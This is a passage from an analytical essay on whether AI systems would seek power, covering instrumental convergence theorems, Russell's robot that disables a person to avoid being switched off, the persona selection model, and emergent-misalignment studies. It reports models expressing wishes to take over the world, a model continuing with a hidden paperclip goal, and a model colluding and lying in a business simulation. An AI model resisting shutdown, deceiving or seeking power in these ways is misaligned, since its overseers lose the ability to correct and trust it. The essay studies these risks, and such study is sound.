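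Firms and states look more promising because their aims differ and they have no genes. An oil company, a university and a government all build up reserves and seek influence over whoever regulates or threatens them. They would be good examples of convergence if they had developed these habits independently of human nature, but they are run by people, often ambitious ones who competed for the job. It is hard to say how much of a company's pursuit of market share comes from its goal of making a profit and how much from its managers.

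### LeCun, Zador and Russell on the need for a drive

A public dispute in 2019 concerned whether power-seeking requires an evolved drive. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. They wrote that intelligence produces no drive for domination "any more than horns do".

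If they are right about where human dominance comes from, a model that copies it is copying a peculiarity of social animals rather than a strategy that any planner would discover. But their conclusion about machines does not follow from the history of animals, because machines can have an ability without evolving it, as aeroplanes do with flight. An AI system can also learn from the writing of creatures that evolved.

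In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby has a small probability, ε, of switching the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot can press a button to disable that person. If a delivery is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − ε if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, however small ε is. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

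LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought it would be unbelievably stupid to build a powerful machine with no safeguards in its objective. In Russell's example, a safeguard could be a penalty, c, for harming people, so that the robot presses the button only if ε is greater than c. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a probability r of retaliation that stops the delivery, the robot should press it only when r is less than ε. He also argued that people think of killing their rivals because it is one of humanity's default solutions, though it isn't particularly common in nature.

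These replies limit Russell's result without refuting it. His robot example proves that a planner can have a reason to disable someone without any drive to dominate, which disproves the claim that only evolved animals would do such a thing. It doesn't prove that real machines would usually have such a reason, because that depends on penalties, risks and alternatives that Russell left out. He thought designers would keep leaving things out, and mentioned social media systems built to maximise clicks. When LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing this some years earlier, Russell took it as proof that the company had started with the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, concluded that they disagreed about whether people could handle objectives that fail to match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success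 and Russell might not.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less strongly than hardwired ones, because otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. Orangutans are an imperfect example, since adult males do fight over females. Even so, an orangutan that feeds alone would gain little from having subordinates, so the convergence thesis should lead us to expect its lack of interest in ruling others.

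An instrumental goal can be strong. For example, someone who has to fly to her sister's wedding may go to great trouble to get an aeroplane ticket because she cares about the wedding. She doesn't need a separate desire for aeroplane tickets, and evolution didn't give her one. If the wedding is moved to her own town, she stops wanting a ticket at once.

An evolved craving for power can persist after it stops serving its original purpose, as it does in people who care about their rank in a video game. These people seek power as a final goal or out of habit, whereas the convergence thesis predicts only that agents will have a reason to seek power when it helps them achieve their goals. So the craving itself is not an example of instrumental convergence. At most, it is a cached strategy that people follow without working out whether power would help, and the strategy is convergent only if the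 behaviour it produces would also serve agents with other goals.

### Could AI systems evolve such drives themselves?

LeCun's argument would also fail if AI systems started to evolve. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between companies and between armies will subject AI systems to a form of natural selection. Systems that are good at spreading and at keeping influence will become more common, so AI systems could acquire selfish drives much as animals did.

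The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development looks more like domestication. Wild animals face selection by predators, hunger and rivals, but farmers decide which sheep to breed and often prefer docile ones. Developers and customers likewise choose which AI systems to keep, and can favor obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be serious if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

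The comparison with breeding is fair as long as the breeder can see what he is selecting. A farmer soon notices an aggressive ram, but a developer may not be able to tell an obedient system from one that behaves obediently during tests. In any case, selection among AI systems would again have a single criterion, getting copied or kept. It might produce power-seeking drives, but as with human drives, the question would be whether they help with anything else.

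### What the thesis predicts

Philosophers who have examined the convergence thesis closely think it predicts less than people often suppose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often confused: that power would help agents with many different goals achieve them; that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power; and, the most demanding, that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

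In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but becoming one would take more time than the wealth is worth to him. He also imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery.

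Gallow then asks what we could predict about such an agent if we drew its desires at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two acts, we couldn't predict which it would prefer. For every set of desires that favours one act, there is a mirror-image set that favours the other just as strongly, so each act has a 50% chance of being preferred. This is true even if one act is "seize the power station" and the other is "stay at home", because the agent may care about the acts themselves as well as what they lead to.

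Gallow finds some biases when the agent has more options or can make further choices later. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are less uncertain. In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. It also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. In his example of this last bias, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes of independent random value, the best one comes after the first day with probability 3/4, as at the fork in the path. With 100 prizes, the agent waits on the first day with probability 99%.

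However, a bias towards more choices is not always a bias towards power, or even towards staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death, and face the same choice again if it survives. The dangerous option can lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires is likely to take it. A world without other people might also offer fewer choices, since other people keep giving us decisions to make. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

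Thorstad raises another difficulty about what we are counting. Suppose a builder adds 100 identical broom cupboards to the hall on the left, each with its own door. If each cupboard counts as a separate place with its own random value, the best place is now on the left with probability 101/104, or about 97%. Yet no sensible agent would go left because of the cupboards. Thorstad's own version replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can only do things like count sheep. By the logic of the theorem, most goals would favour going there. If that seems absurd, it is because we expect an agent to treat all the sheep-counting states much alike. But then we should also doubt the original argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

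He also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent from swapped goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A theorem may count the swapped version, in which robbing her is worth 1 and helping her −100, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to have those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more swapped versions that favour crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal.

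This objection weakens the common-origin claim because human goals came from a particular history, so a theorem about random goals can't explain them. But it also supports the claim, because a language model's goals come from a particular history too, and a large part of that history is human text. The actual motives of the people the model learned from are better evidence of whether it will seek power than a count of possible goals.

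Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He compares positions by the range of results an agent could bring about from them, including results it can only make more or less probable. If one position allows every result another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, almost any agent will choose it, and some will give something up or take a risk to get there. More money or computing power might extend an agent's range in roughly this way.

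Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so often neither position is more powerful overall. To adapt one of Tarsney's proofs, suppose an agent will be sent at random to the garden, library, workshop or kitchen. It can either rule out one place, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or raise the chance of one place to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. Which option is better depends on the agent's preferences.

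| What the agent wants | Chance of a good result if it strikes a place off | Chance of a good result if it favours a place |
|---|---|---|
| Any place except one it dislikes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one particular place | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the rare outcome it likes. Tarsney proves that, without some knowledge of their goals, no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of both.

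He thinks the thesis is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any result it liked would have little reason to refuse that power, unless it expected to do very well anyway or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world with many competing agents, like the present human one, seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life, so the thesis is of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

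Human power-seeking evolved among many rivals of roughly equal strength, so it may be a poor guide to what a calculating agent without serious rivals would do. Such an agent might have reason to take far more than any human drive would suggest, or it might have no use for the dominance displays and grudges that help someone survive among equals.

### How an agent chooses its plans

Turner, who led the work on POWER, has since argued that convergence always depends on how an agent selects its plans. The world determines which plans would work and how much an agent would give up by avoiding harmful ones, but not which plan the agent picks. Some people argue that very ambitious tasks are dangerous in themselves because most plans for achieving them would harm people along the way. Turner objects that talking about "most plans" already involves an assumption about how the agent comes up with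 plans and chooses among them. An agent that dislikes lying will settle on different plans from one that doesn't, even for the same task.

Critics of his argument point out that counting plans can still give a good first guess. A gas spreads through two connected containers because nearly all arrangements of its particles are spread out, although a very clever device could in principle sort the particles to one side. Perhaps most AI systems will resemble the gas, with nothing like the sorting device. That depends on how developers train them, so even this defence relies on facts about the agent.

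The fork in the path shows how much the selection rule matters. In the table below, the values of the four places are again independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| How the agent chooses | Probability of going right |
|---|---|
| Finds the best of the four places | 75% |
| Picks at random among places that are good enough | 75% |
| Tosses a coin at the fork, then looks for the best place | 50% |
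| Takes the garden, which is nearest, if its value is at least 0.2, and otherwise goes right | 20% |

The agent that picks at random among good-enough places goes right as often as the maximising agent, because more of the acceptable places are on the right. Satisficing is therefore no protection if the agent searches widely before it stops. The last agent also accepts less than the best, but it tries the nearest option first and usually stops there.

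Now consider an agent that learned from people how to choose. Suppose thousands of people have come to the fork, with goals spread evenly over the four places, and each took the path to the place they wanted. Three quarters went right. A model that learned only how often people take each path would go right 75% of the time, as often as an agent that finds the best place.

The two differ when the goal is to reach the garden. The calculating agent always goes left, but the model still goes right three times out of four, because it learned how often people went right and not why. Averaged over all four goals, it takes the correct path only 5/8 of the time, which is worse than if it always went right. The tendency it copied came from convergence among the people at the fork, but the model doesn't go right in order to reach a goal. In the terms used here, it shows imitated power-seeking with a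 convergent history.

A language model can learn more than this, since text often describes people's goals as well as their actions. If the model learns that people who want the garden go left and people who want the library go right, it has learned how people's choices depend on their goals. When someone gives it a new goal, it can then respond much as a calculating agent would. Most goals would lead it to the right, and Turner's condition for convergence would hold because the model selects plans according to its goal. Its power-seeking would still be convergent even though it copied this way of selecting plans from humans.

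But people don't choose like ideal planners, and the model would learn that too. Suppose the path to the right is more prestigious, and a fifth of the people who want the garden go right because they like to be seen there. A model that predicts people accurately will also send a fifth of its garden-seekers the wrong way. Those choices come from the craving for status and don't help the model achieve its goal or most other goals it might have. Human caution would have the opposite effect if some people who wanted the library stayed on the left because the path to the right belonged to somebody else.

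## How can human text pass strategies for gaining power to a language model?

A language model learns from human text how often people seek power. Whether it also learns when and why they do depends on how well people understand their own strategies and how much of that understanding they write down.

Imagine an old trading port where ships often sink and nobody sells insurance. After a wreck, merchants who keep plenty of silver can buy a new ship, while those who put everything into cargo go bankrupt. After a few decades, most of the surviving firms keep plenty of silver. Some owners have worked out why this helps. Others are cautious by nature or have copied a rich neighbour, and they survive just as well.

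The firms then teach their apprentices never to let the chest fall below a year's costs, and the discovery becomes a custom. An inherited urge to save could also preserve the behaviour, though the evidence for one is weak. The rule about the chest includes nothing about wrecks or insurance. If insurers later set up in the port, the silver would earn more in trade, and a firm that kept filling its chest would be following a cached strategy that was no longer the most profitable.

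### Customs that work without an explanation

The merchants could probably have explained their rule if asked. But Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human culture, argues that people often can't explain the customs they depend on. One of his examples is manioc, a staple root in the Amazon that contains a lot of cyanide until people process it. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, they scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then let them stand for two days. Few have ever seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody departs from the custom, and they see it as just what they have always done.

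The Scholar's Stage's *tradition is smarter than you are* quotes a passage in which Henrich imagines a mother who experiments with the recipe. She finds a much shorter process that removes the bitter taste, so she adopts it and has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning. Henrich calls the recipe's steps "causally opaque", meaning an individual can't easily work out what each one is for.

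Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* questions whether the people who process manioc are imitating blindly. Taste does give them some guide to whether a root is safe, but in Henrich's story the bitterness disappears before the danger does, so taste could explain only some of the steps. People may also understand part of how a custom works. *Cultural evolution* (2021), which discusses a study of how Hadza hunters understand their bows, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding, which is a weaker claim than that it evolves without any.

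Some customs for gaining power may be opaque too. Suppose a chief gives away most of his harvest at a yearly feast because he believes the ancestors require it. The feast also wins him allies. A clever successor who sees only the waste might cancel the feast and lose those allies. So people who don't know why a custom works can do better by copying it than by calculating whether it is worthwhile. This matters less for money or weapons, since almost anyone can see what they are good for.

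### From custom to text to model

Suppose a merchant's grandson writes a memoir. He describes the chest because he remembers it, and he probably gives a reason for it, perhaps that his grandfather never had to beg for a loan. The reason may be true, or he may have invented it to make sense of a family habit. He is unlikely to mention the lack of insurance if nobody he knew had heard of insurance. Writers tend to leave out what everyone around them takes for granted, and this can include the conditions that made a strategy work.

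Text can also contain more than the followers of a custom knew, so a model that learns from Henrich's work can learn about the cyanide. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a model explaining a human drive. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, why humans crave sugar, it answered that ripe fruit gave our ancestors quick energy when calories were scarce. It added that the craving made sense only while sugar was rare. The model had learned the conditions in which the behaviour made sense, along with the behaviour. It also wrote about "our bodies" and "our biology", as though it had the craving itself.

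Training on the next token then encodes whatever helps to predict the text. Suppose a model learns from 100 stories about merchants who must decide whether to fill the chest. In 90 of them there is no insurance, and the merchant fills it. In the other 10 insurance is cheap, and he doesn't. If the stories mention insurance, the model can predict better by learning that insured merchants behave differently. If nothing in the stories distinguishes the two situations, the model has to give the same probability, q, to filling the chest every time. Its total loss on these decisions is

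−90 log q − 10 log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = 0.9. A model that continues such a story will then have the merchant fill his chest nine times out of ten even in safe times, when none of the merchants in the stories did.

A good model can use faint clues, such as a date or a passing mention of an underwriter, so it may still retain the condition. But this training rewards the model for predicting what the merchants did, so learning what would have served them best matters only if it improves that prediction.

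### The planner and the copier

Losing the conditions could change a system's behaviour. For example, a planner and a copier might each have a goal worth 10 units of value and the option of first giving up 1 unit to acquire a resource. The planner estimates its chance of success without the resource, p, and with it, p′. It acquires the resource only if 10(p′ − p) is greater than 1, which means the resource must add more than 0.1 to its chance of success. The copier has learned that people in its position usually acquire such resources, so it does the same without checking whether the resource adds that much.

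| Resource | Chance of success without and with it | Value without it | Value with it, minus the cost | Planner | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, when it helps a lot | 0.40 and 0.70 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Acquires it | Acquires it |
| Money, when it helps a little | 0.90 and 0.95 | 9.0 | 8.5 | Stops | May acquire it anyway |
| A second copy of itself | 0.40 and 0.70 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Acquires it | May not |

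When success is already likely, more money still improves the odds, but the gain is smaller than what the planner gives up to get it. The planner therefore stops seeking money, while a copier that continues loses half a point. An extra copy of itself is worth as much to the planner as money was when money helped a lot, so the planner makes one. The copier has no human habit to follow here, because no human has ever run a second copy of themselves.

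A real language model might copy itself anyway. People recruit allies and train successors, which is a little like copying oneself, and science fiction includes machines that copy themselves. A model that generalises from either could find a strategy that no person has carried out.

The copier's habit can be sensible. Suppose that in a fraction f of its decisions the money helps a lot, so acquiring it gains 2, and in the rest acquiring it loses 0.5. A copier that always acquires the money gains 2f − 0.5(1 − f) on average, which is above zero if f is more than 0.2. The planner avoids the losses but uses effort worth k to work out each case, so it gains 2f − k on average. The habit does better when k is greater than 0.5(1 − f). If the money helps a lot in nine decisions out of ten, that means any k above 0.05.

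This is one reason to expect selection and custom to store strategies, since working everything out afresh takes a lot of effort. But a stored strategy can start to do harm when the world changes. In the same calculation, if the money comes to help a lot only one time in ten, the habit loses 0.25 per decision on average, while the planner stops acquiring money in most cases.

### Whose conduct people write about

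A language model's habits also depend on whose behaviour its training text describes, and text is a biased sample of human conduct. A theft from an open office safe may be recorded in a court file and perhaps retold in a film, while someone who finds the safe open and shuts it is unlikely to write about it.

Success stories also distort the record by making bids for power seem more likely to succeed than they are. Suppose 100 executives try to seize control of their companies and 10 succeed. If 8 of the winners and 8 of the 90 losers publish memoirs, half of the memoirs describe a success, although only one in ten attempts succeeded. Even a model that weighs the drawbacks of an attempt against the benefits would overestimate the benefits if it learned the odds from these books.

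Strategy manuals are closer to the theory of instrumental convergence. Someone writing a book on negotiation or office politics doesn't know what each reader wants, so the natural advice is whatever would help most readers, such as making allies early and never revealing how badly you need the deal. If a model picks up power-seeking from such a book, it does copy a strategy that serves many different goals, though these are still goals that people have, in a world full of other people.

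Novels depend on conflict, so schemers are far more common in them than in most workplaces, but they often lose in the end. A model could learn from this that ambitious people are common, that they tend to fail, or both. It could also learn how villains talk and plot without learning whether their plots would work in real life.

Human text also includes stories about AIs with ambitions that no human has had. Marks and colleagues name the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as bad role models. They report that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips. In one test, they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. More likely,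 the model treated the character as an AI and gave it the sort of secret goal that AIs have in stories.

Paperclips became a standard example through philosophical arguments about what a single-minded machine would do. So a model that copies the paperclip story may be copying a writer's conclusion that power is useful for almost any goal. The strategy would then trace back to instrumental convergence. But the common-origin claim also requires the strategy to have spread among people, and the model could have learned it directly from the writer's published argument.

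### The persona selection model

All this explains how a model could learn strategies for gaining power, but not how it could become disposed to use them. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues describe in work published by Anthropic, is an account of how that might happen. They don't claim that its ideas are original, and a version of them also appears in Amodei's essay.

A language model learns to simulate characters during pretraining. In one example, a model that had only been pretrained completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition, but that doesn't mean the model wanted the job.

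Post-training then selects and refines one character, which the paper calls the Assistant. The paper compares the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. It recommends predicting what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant would do. If the Assistant is ambitious, the model can act on ambition as well as describe it, because the Assistant is the character that carries out users' requests.

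A forum copy of the essay, *the persona selection model* (2026), sets out the selection step more formally. Pretraining produces a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and each training example serves as evidence about which of them is the real one. If the Assistant gives response y to request x, the updating works roughly like Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

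Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is careful, 9% that it is sloppy and 1% that it is malicious. A careful Assistant would write code with a particular security hole 1% of the time, a sloppy one 30% and a malicious one 60%. If training shows the Assistant writing such code, the probabilities become about 21% careful, 64% sloppy and 14% malicious. Training on insecure code has therefore made a malicious Assistant 14 times more likely, even though nobody trained the model to be malicious, and a malicious Assistant would also do other harmful things.

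The Assistant may not be one consistent character, since a distribution over possible characters remains after training and the conversation can shift it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related worry that, because developers shape the Assistant from fragments of many people's personas, it may inherit a mix of values that nobody intended. That mix could include ambition even if the character is mostly kind and helpful.

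### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 result from Betley and colleagues persuaded many people of this view. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. Fine-tuning is a further, usually short, round of training on a narrow set of examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

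The result makes sense if training changes what the model represents about the Assistant's character. This would also explain why the effect disappears when the user explicitly asks for insecure code, since an Assistant who writes it on request is only following instructions. In a similar experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for instance, that the United States had 38 states.

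A commenter on the forum copy objected that supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not evil, so the account would also have fitted a model that stayed friendly. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and that what matters is whether malice becomes more common than before. Both points hold in the invented numbers above, because carelessness remains the most likely explanation while malice becomes much more likely. The commenter admitted that the bird names were harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

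The stronger evidence comes from inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. They looked for features that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice or insecure code, then strengthened or weakened them. The most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

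Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for wrong answers. A reward is a single number that doesn't describe a villain, so they suggest that the training drew on something already in the model. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Just 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the misalignment in a GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code.

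These experiments provide only indirect evidence about power-seeking. Wang and colleagues counted answers as misaligned if they showed malicious intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if they merely expressed a desire for more power. However, they noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control than models trained on bad advice.

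Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a closer link with power. They fine-tuned four smaller open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to test questions were misaligned. They could also misalign models trained on harmless answers by strengthening a single feature, which in one case made 62% of responses misaligned. Most of the features that did this concerned the pursuit of power and control, with ethics as an obstacle, and the researchers gave them names such as "Machiavellian Strategist". In one model, weakening a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment to about 1%.

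The comparison with Bayes' rule is loose, though. A perfect Bayesian who saw thousands of examples that pointed to malice would be almost certain of it, but the misaligned models still gave acceptable answers to most questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the effect as broad but uneven. They could partly predict a model's scores on different questions after the narrow training from its internal activity before that training. This fits the idea that pretraining and earlier post-training influence which parts of a bad character appear.

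### How early models learn these characters

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed another way to find a character trait inside a model. They prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and record its average internal activity in each case. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers called a persona vector:

v = h⁺ − h⁻

Here h⁺ is the model's average activity while it shows the trait, and h⁻ is its average activity while it shows the opposite. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity as it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and showed that both prompts and training can shift a model along them.

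In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when these vectors form, using OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect early on, which the researchers attribute to how common and simple the trait is online. The vector for humour had barely emerged by the end.

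A vector from early pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. Post-training made the model less likely to behave in an evil way unprompted but didn't remove the direction, so the model could still play the character. The cosine similarity between the early and later vectors was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. "Evil" here means harming or manipulating people. None of the four traits in the study was ambition, so whether a vector for ambition forms as early is still unknown.

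### Knowing a strategy and using it

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kinds of human writing that might have produced the features that cause misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, blogs on political or moral subjects, and fan pages about fictional characters. They couldn't show that the models had learned the features from such documents, because the models' training data is secret and they had to search a similar public collection instead. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

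They then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves. This mostly made the models incoherent, which suggests that training on text about domination isn't enough to create a disposition toward it. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When another AI model turned the same material into requests and replies, training on those produced up to 10.8% misalignment with only 5% incoherence. Similar dialogues based on random documents had a weaker effect, so the content of the villain documents also mattered.

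Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of assistant. A web page about a tyrant gives the model information about tyrants, whereas a dialogue in which the assistant answers like a tyrant gives it information about the assistant. The researchers can't rule out the simpler explanations that AI-written text is easier for a model to learn from or that dialogue is the format these models expect. The result also comes from brief training of a finished model, so it doesn't show that human text has no effect on dispositions during pretraining, which uses far more of it.

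A model can also play a power-hungry character without acting on the character's ambition. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested six models at 2,824 decision points each in simulated stories, and compared what each did with and without a character description. The character Isolde Varne places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. At a point where her priorities called for forceful action, the model playing her switched to a more cautious choice, and it made the same switch without her description. *ANIMASK* (2026) reports that a model can describe its character's persona accurately in interviews and still make the decisions it would make without the character description.

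But plain information about the Assistant can become a disposition. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Similarly, a model trained on many statements that AI systems want power might seek power once it learns that it is an AI system. Researchers have begun to test this by changing how AI behaves in the texts used for pretraining.

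### Does all the agency belong to the character?

Marks and colleagues expect that, if the persona selection model is right, dangerous behaviour will come from familiar human traits such as "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment". They think researchers could look for these traits inside a model using what they know about human characters. But they are unsure whether the Assistant persona accounts for all of an AI system's agency, meaning its preferences about the future and its choice of actions for their consequences.

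They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask while pursuing goals no human has had. In between, training could create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to choose whichever character holds a user's attention, even though none of the characters cares about engagement.

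The paper gives two main reasons to expect most agency to belong to the Assistant. First, post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new and mostly draw out abilities it already has, though how far this is true is poorly understood. Second, adapting a simulated character is a simple way for a model to do well in post-training, because it can already simulate agents with many different goals and developers mostly train assistants to do things that a helpful person might do. But the paper also notes that networks have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without any human examples, so training can create agency that doesn't come from human characters.

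One of their own experiments counts against the view that a finished assistant is purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle and a plan for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It chose the puzzle's side of the coin 88% of the time and the poisoning side 1%. In many variations, the version without post-training usually gave both sides about 50%. The model's preferences affected text that wasn't supposed to come from the Assistant. A shoggoth with preferences of its own could explain this, but so could traits of the Assistant leaking into other characters.

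The cause of power-seeking is just as hard to identify. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. It may have been playing a ruthless trader like those in business books, or it may have worked out that collusion would be profitable. One of the authors wrote in reply to a forum comment that either kind of agency could produce power-seeking and that the two are hard to tell apart. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more sceptical, arguing that theories about personas don't fully explain how AI behaves now or will behave in future.

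## Do human restraints come along with human ambition?

A model that learns from human text how people gain power also learns how they hold back. A merchant's memoir that describes his chest of silver may also describe how he kept his word to a struggling rival and why he stopped buying ships once he had four. A model that copied him would copy his restraint as well as his ambition.

Those restraints may not last if the merchant's situation changes. A restraint can be a strategy that works only under certain conditions, or a value that people hold whether or not it benefits them. If the merchant kept his word because the rival could have ruined his name in the port, he loses that reason when the rival goes bankrupt. The bankruptcy makes no difference if he kept it because he thinks breaking a promise is wrong.

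### Reciprocity

The biologist Robert Trivers explained in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) how natural selection could favour helping someone who isn't a relative. In his example, a drowning man has a 1/2 chance of dying if nobody helps him. A rescuer has a 1/20 chance of drowning, in which case both die. If the two men are likely to swap roles one day, each exchanges a 1/2 risk of death for two risks of 1/20, or about 1/10. The exchange breaks down if the rescued man later refuses to help. Trivers proposed that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved to keep such exchanges going, and someone who feels grateful returns a favour without working out whether doing so benefits them.

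The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the same problem around 1980 by inviting researchers to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

- If both cooperate, each gets 3.
- If both defect, each gets 1.
- If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But a simple program called tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then does whatever the other player did in the previous round.

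We can work out when cooperation pays by assuming a harsher partner, who cooperates until the first defection and never again. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

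3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

When δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. When δ is 0.3, defection is worth about 5.4 and cooperation about 4.3. So a player that cares nothing for its partner will still cooperate if it cares enough about its own future payoffs.

### When the partner can't retaliate

Now suppose the partner cannot retaliate and must keep cooperating. Defection then yields 5 in every round and cooperation yields 3, so defection is better whatever the discount factor. Patience makes the problem worse. With δ at 0.9, defection is worth 50 in total and cooperation is worth 30, so the player gains 20 by defecting, compared with less than 3 when δ is 0.3.

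Most advantages in power are less complete than this. Let r be the probability that the partner can retaliate as described above, and suppose that otherwise it can never retaliate. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if r × δ is at least 0.5. A player with δ at 0.9 would keep the bargain as long as it thought the chance of retaliation was at least 56%. If it became strong enough to reduce that chance to 40%, it would have reason to break the bargain.

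A weak partner may still be able to walk away. If that leaves the defector with nothing in later rounds, cooperating is the better choice once δ reaches 0.4, so the threat of losing a partner deters defection more than the threat of fighting one. This threat protects only partners who have something the stronger player still needs. Onlookers may also refuse to deal with a cheat, but this deters cheating only if they too have something to offer.

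An AI system that kept bargains only because of this calculation would therefore stop keeping them once it had a large enough advantage. A norm copied from humans might last longer. A traveller tips a waiter she will never see again because she is used to tipping, not because she has worked out that it benefits her. If a model has learned reciprocity as a cached strategy of this kind, it may keep its word even to people who can no longer punish it. In that respect, a model that copies human habits would be safer than one that works out for itself when reciprocity pays.

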